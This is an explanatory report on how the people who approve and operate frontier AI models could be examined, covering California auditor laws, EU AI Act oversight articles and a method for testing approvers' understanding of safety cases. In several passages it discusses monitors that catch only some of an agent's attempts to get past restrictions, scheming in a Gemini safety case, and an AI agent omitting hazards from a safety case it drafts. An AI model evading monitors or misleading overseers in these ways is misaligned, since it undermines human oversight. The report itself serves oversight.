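All of that has a right answer, more or less, but the decision does not, because it also depends on what an agent could reach if it got past the restriction, how many missed attempts the company should tolerate, and how much three weeks of use is worth. One good candidate might refuse approval until the company had run the evaluation another thousand times, which at the same rate would add about 20 attempts and give a much better estimate of the monitor's performance. Another might approve the model for 100 employees whose work involved no sensitive systems, and use the experience to improve the monitor. I expect experienced reviewers to defend either answer.

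An examiner can still identify many errors. A candidate has misread the evidence if they approve the model because the monitor "catches 75%", or refuse because the agent made any attempts at all, without asking what those attempts could have led to. A condition that nobody could enforce, such as asking 3,000 employees to watch for suspicious behaviour, deserves few marks. An exam like this can identify people who should not be approving models, but using it to rank those who could would be difficult.

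Multiple-choice questions could hide the examiner's own view of how much risk is acceptable. ISACA tells candidates to look for the "best" of four options. If an examiner did the same with four release decisions, the answer key would reflect that view. Written answers avoid this, but marking them takes judgement, which can lead to legal challenges. Engineering examiners have been put off such questions for that reason. At a minimum, two people should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks, and the certifier should publish how often they agree.

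### Simulated release decisions

A more realistic test would give the candidate a few hours to work on a complete release file containing evaluation results, a safety case, a report on safeguards and some internal objections. The candidate could question actors or real specialists playing the evaluation team, ask for further tests, and receive some of the results. Partway through, the examiners could add a new finding and see whether the candidate changed course. The ISO/IEC draft allows practical and observational exams as well as written ones, so a certifier could build a scheme around such a test.

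The simulation tests several things that a written paper can't. Approvers have to work out whom to ask about things they don't know, and a candidate who never speaks to the person who built the monitor has shown an important weakness. Examiners could also run the exercise with a whole committee and give the most junior member evidence that contradicts the chief executive's opinion, to see whether it comes up in the discussion.

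Candidates will be cautious in a test, and the easiest way to look responsible is to refuse approval. Some of the files should therefore describe models that are safe enough to release. If four of the eight files contained a serious flaw, a candidate who rejected all eight would be right only half the time.

A small number of files also gives a noisy score. Suppose a candidate would find 70% of the flaws that examiners might plant. With five flaws in one file, the standard error of the score is about 20 percentage points, and with 20 flaws across four files it is about 10. The true error is probably larger, because a candidate who knows little about biological weapons may miss every flaw in the file on that subject. Four files at half a day each would take a chief executive two days, and writing the files would take far more time.

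Old cases would be easier to prepare, but candidates may remember how they turned out. For example, anybody who worked at a frontier company in 2026 would be suspicious of a file in which network isolation was the main barrier around a cyber evaluation. Invented cases avoid this problem until the first candidates describe them to colleagues, which might happen within a week in such a small profession. Whoever writes an invented case also decides what its flaws are, so the expected answer can omit flaws the writer didn't notice.

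The biggest difference between a simulated release and a real one is that nothing is at stake in the simulation. A three-week delay has no consequences for the candidate, no competitor is about to launch, and no manager is waiting for an answer. A candidate can show good judgement there and still give way to pressure at work. Examiners could imitate some of the pressure with a deadline and an impatient executive, but candidates would know that the executive could not affect their pay.

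For operators, simulation is a better exam. A replayed incident has a known outcome, takes half an hour and can use the company's own monitoring tools, and staff can create new versions by changing the details. For approvers, simulation is better suited to training and to screening out people who make serious errors than to setting a precise pass mark. Examiners could also question an approver about the model actually awaiting release instead of an invented file, so that the test would involve real stakes.

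## California and the European Union set competence rules for auditors and overseers

California law sets competence rules for outsiders who audit AI systems, and EU law sets them for people who oversee certain systems in use. Neither requires anyone to pass an exam before approving or operating a frontier model. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. He then issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought their deadlines forward after the summer's attacks by AI agents.

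### A public list of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will forbid anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

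That definition may leave out some of the most important work. Another California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a check on whether OpenAI had followed its framework would probably be covered. A test of how well a model can break into computers might not be covered if no state law required it. A team doing both jobs for the same company could therefore have to register for only one of them.

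To register, auditors must list the Californian laws under which they work and describe their services in no more than 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and explains any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The form includes a question about "any relevant certifications or accreditations", but auditors can register without any. Someone who had passed the open-book exam for the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate could list it. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

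AB 1405 requires the people assigned to each audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit". A biologist and a security engineer can therefore make up for each other's gaps, as they could under Liang and McMeekin's proposal to certify whole teams. But the law doesn't require anyone to assess the team before it starts. The agency can investigate reports of violations, so it will probably learn about a weak team only after somebody complains. The agency can also adopt further professional standards on competence, which might eventually include an exam.

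Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but frontier AI often has none. OpenAI made the same point about the outside assessors it is bringing into the company, in a statement quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The rules on audit reports are more exacting. The auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that the team did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. A release approver who read such a report would at least know what the audit had not covered.

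Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules on reports and independence. Their licence is the only one the law recognises that requires an exam, and that exam is in accountancy. Accountants know how to gather evidence and document a disagreement with a client, which is useful in any audit. Their professional code also requires competence, so a firm that cannot interpret a test for dangerous capabilities would have to bring in someone who can.

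### Changing sides

AB 1405 is more precise about independence than about competence. An auditor may not examine its own work, and may not take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and either had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or materially participated in it.

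Suppose an engineer who helped build OpenAI's monitoring system leaves in March 2029 to join an audit firm. The firm could not assign the engineer to an audit of that system until March 2030. It could immediately assign a former OpenAI colleague who had worked only on billing, provided the colleague had no other conflict, such as owning OpenAI shares.

The law is more lenient with auditors who want to join the company they are auditing. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids them to seek, negotiate for or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can apply as soon as their work on it ends, and someone who hopes to do so has a reason to avoid offending the company. However, few employers hire people with these skills, so the longer ban might have led some experts to refuse audit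 work to keep their job options open.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the finding. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the agency refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors. The Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measures and methods to do so.

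Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they engage "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law does not define "sufficient" or require an exam, and leaves the agency to develop the detailed criteria. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's competence.

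To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers will be the IVOs' customers. A company that expects an audit may prefer criteria that a lenient auditor can meet. Drawing the engineers from rival companies should help a little, because a standard that suits one company may not suit another.

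The legislature had considered a much stronger law. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for safety well beyond it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the changes but still considered a state framework for IVOs premature. Lawmakers had previously dropped from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

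As a result, nobody in California has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an IVO's audit is relevant to the company's defense but not conclusive. IVOs can charge market rates, but their payment cannot depend on what they find.

Newsom's order of 18 September gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable. Mondaq still gives 1 January 2029 as the date when registration becomes legally mandatory for auditors. Registration should therefore be open but voluntary for about 13 months.

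### The November recommendations

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger rules. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, and Newsom released them on 18 November. Under the recommendations, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

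IVOs would then need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported. The IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

A licence that depends on expertise creates a problem when only a few employees have that expertise. Suppose an IVO has twelve staff, two of whom understand biological weapons, and both leave in the same month. The IVO is still competent to test for cyberattacks, but it would have to stop if the state revoked its whole licence. If the state did nothing, the IVO could keep signing biological assessments that nobody there was qualified to make. The state could avoid both outcomes by issuing a separate licence for each type of risk,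 or by requiring IVOs to report the loss of named experts.

The shutdown power would require officials to judge frontier models too. To order a shutdown, an official would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Like a developer deciding whether to release a model, the official would have to judge whether it was too dangerous to run, but might have only hours and would know the model less well. An official with little experience of frontier models would depend heavily on the IVOs.

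None of this is binding without legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill, which he wants passed before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, leaving little more than two weeks to meet his deadline. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In his statement to CalMatters, Becerra singled out incident reporting and the shutdown power, but not the licensing of auditors.

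### Human overseers in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer to regulating operators, with three articles on the competence of people who work with AI.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. As adopted, it required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to give staff sufficient literacy, taking into account their education, their experience and the setting in which they use the system. It required no test, and the European Commission told companies that they needed no certificate and could keep their own records of training. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the companies' duty and instead requiring only that it and governments encourage literacy, again without a test.

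Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess who can have a loan. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
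- stop it safely

Article 14's requirements would make a good outline for an operator's exam. An examiner could show candidates a hundred outputs, some of them wrong, and count how many errors each candidate accepted. But Article 14 mainly governs the product, so a provider can meet it by building a clear display and a working stop button, even if the person who uses them is poorly trained.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the support they need. The authority requirement is valuable because an overseer who knows that a result is wrong can do very little if they need a manager's permission to reject it. Article 26 doesn't specify how to establish that someone is competent, so the employer decides, much as a medicine manufacturer does for the person who runs a tablet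 press.

When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person would wrongly confirm 5% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 0.25% of false matches. The real figure is probably higher, because a poor photograph can mislead both people and the second may be less careful after hearing that the first has agreed.

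A 2026 EU law known as the Omnibus amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, most operators at frontier companies will fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. Under the Act, a recruiter who checks an automated ranking of job applicants is overseeing a high-risk system, but a responder at OpenAI who reads alerts from a training run is not. Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers has a similar gap.

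### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU has separate rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

Under the code, a company should allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. Somebody must be responsible for the risks from each model, somebody must oversee how the company manages them, and somebody must provide assurance that the process works. The person who supports and monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, should not also run the parts of the business that create the risk. This independence rule applies to individuals close to the release decision. Companies should also give these people enough resources and access to information, but the code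 does not require these people to pass a test.

It sets higher standards for the people who evaluate models. Outside evaluators should have significant expertise in the type of risk they assess, along with technical skill and experience in testing models. Anthropic's policy also sets higher standards for evaluators.

The code also lets a developer go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searched early, failed to appoint one, and takes the extra uncertainty into account. The rule is sensible while experts are scarce, but it gives a company that dislikes outside scrutiny little reason to search hard.

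### Voluntary plans in Washington and London

The American federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro reported that OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors partly as a way to keep its commitments under the accord.

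A board committee could be a useful check on a chief executive who approves releases, if its members understand the evidence. A committee that cannot follow a safety case will tend to accept the account of whoever presents it. The British regulators' proposal to let banks appoint the chairs of board committees without prior approval raises the same concern.

Britain has gone further in treating AI assurance as a profession. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposed a consortium to develop the basic materials for the profession, including a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It described professional certification or registration as a promising later step. The Association for Computing Machinery wanted the same order for software engineers, with agreed skills before certification. This is slower than California's approach, but an exam based on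 an agreed list of skills would be easier to defend than one written to meet a deadline.

### Nobody examines the approver

The table compares the main roles under these rules. The bottom row is for the person who approves a model's release.

| Role | Competence requirement | Test | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered AI auditor, California | Each audit team must have the necessary skills between them | None | Government Operations Agency |
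| Accountant who audits AI, California | The profession's own standards | Accountancy exam | California Board of Accountancy |
| IVO, California | Staff with sufficient technical expertise | Agency reviews an application | Government Operations Agency |
| Overseer of a high-risk system, EU | Necessary competence, training and authority | Employer decides | Employer |
| Outside evaluator under the EU code | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing | Developer decides | Developer |
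| Release approver | None in AB 1405, SB 813 or the three EU articles that applies to the role as such | None | The company |

AB 1405 and SB 813 do not mention release approvers. A chief executive at a European company might need some AI literacy under the original Article 4, but so might anyone else there who uses a chatbot for work.

Auditors could still examine approvers indirectly. In a covered audit, they check the controls a company needs to comply with the law, and a competent signatory is arguably one of those controls. If a developer promised in its published framework that nobody would approve a release without passing an internal assessment, SB 53 would require the company to keep that promise, and an auditor could ask for the results. But the company writes the framework, so it can avoid this scrutiny by leaving out any such promise.

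Lawmakers may have begun with auditors because auditors are easier to regulate. They sell a service, which the state can forbid them to advertise, and they have fewer allies than the companies that employ release approvers. But a good audit only improves the evidence, and someone inside the company still has to read it and decide whether to release the model.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

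Auditors worry most about who pays them and who gives them access. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asks what they are leaving out to keep their access and contracts.

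METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how dependent an evaluator can be on the company it is investigating. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and that the model that did the work came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's help doesn't make the findings wrong, but OpenAI could have refused to give it. METR could hardly have read tens of thousands of agents' messages without a capable model, and few charities could pay such a bill for one investigation.

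SB 813's ban on payment by result does not solve this. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing the next contract from 10% to 40%. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, even though nobody has tied any payment to the findings. If a state official assigned the work to qualified evaluators at random, the report would not affect who got the next contract. Under the November recommendations, California would consider such a system.

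Other proposals would stop AI companies from paying their evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that one body accredit and fund evaluators. That body would need protection of its own, because an evaluator that lost its accreditation would also lose its income.

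Limited access can constrain assessors as much as limited money. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's new assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for much more, including full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

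Finding enough qualified people may be harder than writing rules for them. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the skills that a proper evaluation can require. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also want auditors to examine the incentives inside a company, which takes different training. AB 1405's 12-month bar will also keep some former employees of AI companies from doing the audits they understand best. The loss should be modest, because the bar is short and they can audit competitors in the meantime.

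Compulsory audits would increase demand for auditors before supply could catch up. O'Shaughnessy also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Which of them is right will depend partly on the auditors' experience, because an experienced auditor is more likely to ask for a test missing from a well-organised file that could satisfy an inexperienced one.

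## Testing an approver on the decision at hand

A well-organised file can mislead the person who approves a release as easily as it misleads an auditor. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a decision-maker understands the case for a particular deployment. The approver would answer questions about the model they are deciding whether to approve, rather than sit a general exam on AI safety.

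### When a safety case stops being evidence

A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues think it is now weaker evidence of their understanding, because pressure to release systems faster leaves companies less time for scrutiny, and because AI can now draft documents that look coherent even if nobody has worked through the argument.

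Drafting an assurance case may be what teaches people about the system. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who produce them despite struggling. If decision-makers learn about the system through that struggle, an AI that removes it leaves them less informed, even when its document is just as good.

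Reviewers find the damage hard to notice in themselves. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, points to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Most people think they know how a zip works until they try to describe it. A reviewer who has read a fluent safety case three times may have the same confidence because they haven't had to explain it.

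In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments. Eight described a study of how well this worked, but none showed an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument. Graydon and Lehman also reproduced Google's AI-generated answer to a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The answer was about personal protective equipment instead, and listed sensible steps for building a safety case alongside advice on masks and gloves.

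Models have improved a lot since then and probably make fewer mistakes like that, but rarer mistakes are easier to miss. Graydon and Lehman were mainly concerned with the human reader. Supervising an AI's argument is a different task from writing one, and they said nobody knew how well people do it.

### The Understanding Basis and the Personal Understanding Statement

The method uses two documents. Experts on the system write the Understanding Basis, which justifies why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They start from a safety case and add several checks:

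- whether the argument holds together when people look for reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call "defeaters"
- whether the evidence really bears on the claims
- whether the simplifications are "true enough" for this decision
- whether the case agrees with what other fields know, and explains any disagreement

The check on simplifications comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that models can improve understanding by leaving things out. Physicists, for example, learn a lot by studying imaginary frictionless surfaces. The assumption that attempts to talk Astra past its restrictions are independent is true enough to show how a small failure rate adds up over many attempts, but not to predict how often an attacker would succeed.

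The experts also check whether their case holds together only because they left out awkward facts, played down dissent or drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

The approver writes the Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. To support this claim, the approver must show that they understand the safety justification, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and the choice of frame, meaning why the company is making this decision instead of another.

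The rest depends on how the decision is framed. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to help write their software. An executive there could understand the agent and its risks thoroughly without asking whether training the human programmers would raise productivity just as well. The statement would then fail because the executive had understood the answer to the wrong question.

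The approver must show five abilities for each of the four subjects, which makes 20 combinations. The examples in the table come from the RobotCorp trial.

| Ability | What the approver must do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Rebuild the ways the agent could cause harm, with the safety case closed |
| Explain | Put the argument into his or her own words | Write a page on the risks for a production-line operator |
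| Predict | Say what happens to the case when conditions change | Say which claims weaken if the capacity for human oversight halves |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses | Describe how a saboteur inside the company would bring about an unsafe decision |
| Revise | Say how the case or the decision would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

### Deference and the register of gaps

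No approver can reconstruct every argument in a large safety case, so the statement marks each part as either direct grasp or "warranted deference". Direct grasp means the approver can personally explain and defend the part. Warranted deference means the approver cannot do this, but knows what the part contributes to the case and gives reasons for trusting the people who produced it. An approver who defers on one evaluation but can say what would follow if its result were wrong may still understand enough to decide.

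The approver also keeps a register of what he or she does not understand. Each entry records how well the approver understands the item (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Here is a short register for an invented release, in which a company plans to offer customers an agent that works on their files, with a monitor that reads each session and stops harmful ones.

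| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engineers compressed the model to run on fewer chips | Role only | No, because every safety test used the compressed version | Records the gap and moves on |
| How the company keeps one customer's files separate from another's | Role only | Yes | Defers to the head of security, after an outside firm tried and failed to cross between accounts |
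| Why a monitor tested only in English should work in other languages | Not at all | Yes | Does not sign |

The gap in the approver's knowledge of compression is harmless only because the company ran its safety tests on the compressed model. If it had tested the original model instead, the approver would need to know whether compression could change the model's behaviour.

The approver should not sign without knowing how well the monitor works in languages other than English. Suppose the monitor catches 96% of harmful sessions in English, and 30% of harmful sessions will be in other languages. If it catches only 60% of those, its overall rate falls to about 85% (0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.6), and the share of harmful sessions it misses rises from 4% to almost 15%. The approver doesn't need to know how the monitor processes Portuguese, but somebody has to test how well it does so. Alternatively,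 the company could release the agent in English only, if it can enforce that limit, so that the decision no longer depends on the monitor's performance in other languages.

Some doubts don't fit neatly into a register, so the approver also writes down any unease about the case. Colleagues investigate the unease, and it counts as a defeater if they cannot resolve it. One participant in the RobotCorp trial was uneasy because the safety argument seemed so complete, and worried that a good argument could produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

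### The tests

In the simplest test, the decision-maker retells the argument. In one RobotCorp version, they explain the system without notes to a colleague from another part of the project, then answer questions for 15 minutes. To pass, they must answer without falling back on "the case says so", and the colleague must then be able to restate the hazards and controls correctly. Someone who has memorised the document could give the explanation but would find the questions much harder.

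In another test, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to search the system description for unrecorded problems without AI tools, using a list of prompt words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". Engineers use a similar technique to find hazards in chemical plants. To pass, the decision-maker must find at least two problems that an expert judges to be new and credible.

In the third kind of test, the decision-maker receives a plausible automated analysis that contains a logical flaw. The RobotCorp version contains two or three serious errors, but the decision-maker doesn't know how many. To pass, they must find and explain every error, and well-argued false alarms don't count against them.

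There is good reason to test approvers directly on the decision at hand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems. Faulty advice made people less accurate than they were without any AI. Consulting the assistant also raised their confidence, even when it led them to wrong answers. The problems were much shorter than a safety case, and the participants weren't experts approving a document in their own field. Still, if an approver feels sure of an AI-written summary, that feeling is weak evidence that the summary is right.

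The pass rule is harsh for so short a test. A decision-maker with an independent 90% chance of finding each of three planted errors would find all three only 73% of the time, and one with a 60% chance of finding each would pass 22% of the time. A failed test is therefore a better reason to ask the decision-maker more questions than to remove them from the decision.

In the prediction tests, an expert secretly changes something about the system, such as letting code bypass a check, and the decision-maker writes down what would follow before seeing the expert's answer. RobotCorp requires at least five of six predictions to be correct or well reasoned. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability to demonstrate. It should be harder to fake than explanation, because the decision-maker cannot just repeat the safety case, which describes the system before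 the change.

### What the trial did

Nobody has taken any of these tests. A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, tried out the method for 12 weeks with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They covered two scenarios but role-played only one, RobotCorp, taking the parts of the system's experts and the decision-maker.

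The other scenario used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book claims that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty to prevent it. The team sketched an Understanding Basis but ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement.

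For RobotCorp, the team began with a real safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for Gemini 2.5. In it, Google DeepMind argued that the model, when used internally at Google, was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. RobotCorp could not rely on this argument because it depended on Google's own oversight, and because outside reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

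The team responded by restricting the agent to product developers and designing new controls. It then changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for controls and evidence that might justify deployment later, so it never reached a decision to deploy anything. For Barrett and colleagues, the main finding is that checking what people understood improved the system and the decision as well as the paperwork.

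Each of the four members then prepared the Personal Understanding Statement for one subject. Together they wrote 33 tests, which cover 19 of the 20 combinations, all except how to revise the safety justification. The statements also lacked some parts, including the decision-maker's claim to understand the decision.

Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis themselves. The person responsible for the decision, for example, did not understand at all how the team had arrived at its target of a 1 in 10,000 probability, and recorded that the decision depended on it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a small group that wanted to learn about the method. A busy executive who saw the statement as one more form might write much less.

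### Who marks the answers

The trial's marking scheme shows why the method needs an independent examiner. The decision-maker would mark five of the 33 tests, and the project group would mark eight more by consensus. In one of those five, the decision-maker has accepted a risk on the technical team's word and then learns that the team did not understand it either. The decision-maker would then judge whether his or her own reaction was good enough.

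An honest register is also hard to write alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Lawyers might also discourage honesty, because if a release caused harm, a signed admission that the approver had not understood something important would be valuable evidence for whoever sued the company. The law could reduce this problem by treating a concealed gap in understanding more severely than a recorded one.

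An engineer who helped build the system is usually the best person to plant errors in an analysis, but few engineers would want to fail their own chief executive. An outside assessor has less to fear. The organisations that OpenAI has engaged to examine its models and monitoring could write some of the hidden changes and planted errors, since they will already be studying the evidence. But they would have the usual reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

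### Deference without end

At a large company, the chief executive may defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Suppose each of the three people who defer has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether the next person has good grounds for confidence. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three judge correctly is about 73%. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain of deference.

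Sometimes there is nobody suitable to defer to. The RobotCorp team concluded that it could not defer to anyone on how well its proposed control would work, because the control had no precedent. Frontier developers must often be in this position. A specialist's record with earlier models is good evidence of general skill, but weaker evidence that the specialist understands a failure nobody has seen before.

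A company could limit the problem by letting approvers defer only to a named person who has passed the tests on that part of the case from their own understanding, without deferring to anyone else. The approver would also have to predict what would happen if that person were wrong, which is much easier than doing the specialist's job.

Deference may be hardest to justify when an AI has helped write the safety case. The RobotCorp team treated this as a separate risk, since an agent inside a company could omit hazards or overstate the evidence. Even if the AI did not intend to mislead, the approver would be deferring to an author who cannot be held responsible. The company could require a human specialist to pass the tests on every part that an AI drafted.

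### Little time before a launch

If each of the 33 tests took an hour, an approver would need more than four working days to take them all, and the experts would need longer to prepare and mark them. A delay as long as Astra's would leave time for this, but smaller internal deployments would not always do so.

Barrett and colleagues would spread the work out by using the statement throughout a project instead of as a final sign-off. An approver who found the gap about languages two months before the launch could have the monitor tested in Portuguese, but one who found it the night before would have to delay the launch or ignore the gap. The company could also skip most of the tests and concentrate on the register entries that the decision depends on.

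A deadline creates a different problem if the approver fails. The method allows a verdict that the approver doesn't understand enough, but somebody must then be willing to postpone the release or find another approver. If the board sees the verdict only after the launch, the approver can ignore it.

### What a general certificate would still be needed for

A test on the decision at hand can show whether an approver has noticed, for example, that a particular monitor was tested in only one language. A general certificate shows only that the approver could once answer questions about AI safety. The test's questions are also current when the approver needs the answers, and they can come from the real file instead of invented cases.

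The results apply only to that decision. RobotCorp's safety claim covered three months, and any new version of the model was not allowed to add code to the product until the company had revalidated it. The approver's statement would need updating whenever the claim did. Results from different companies would also be hard to compare, since the approvers would have answered different questions about different models. This makes the method a poor basis for a licence, though a regulator could require companies to use it.

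People can list in the register only the gaps they know about, a weakness that a general exam partly corrects. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked best-of-N sampling, but an approver who had never heard of the technique would not write "I don't know whether the testers used it".

A safety case can be wrong even if the approver understands it. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly, because safety cases were designed for mature systems and cannot rule out unknown risks. They warn that relying on safety cases may create a false sense of safety. Passing all 33 tests might strengthen that false sense of safety in an approver.

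### Assessing a committee

Barrett and colleagues expect the understanding needed for a complex decision to be spread across many people, but they did not test a group of approvers. Bloomfield also lists distributed understanding and groupthink among the issues a fuller method must address. The parts they have developed would still adapt well to a committee.

Each member could write a register alone before the committee meets. An examiner would then map the 20 combinations, noting who understands each part directly and who defers to whom. Suppose five members approve a release and all defer to the same engineer on whether the monitor works. Their five approvals would then depend on one person's understanding of the monitor, and that person might not be on the committee. The examiner would see this in five separate registers but could easily miss it in a joint one.

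A committee that covers every specialism can still miss risks that span several of them. An examiner could test for this with a hidden change that affects several members' fields. For example, the change might let customers connect the model to a laboratory's ordering system. The biologist should notice an easier way to obtain dangerous materials, and the security specialist should notice that someone could place orders through a stolen account. Somebody then has to combine these findings and say whether the conditions for release still hold. If nobody does, the committee has failed, even if each member gave a good answer.

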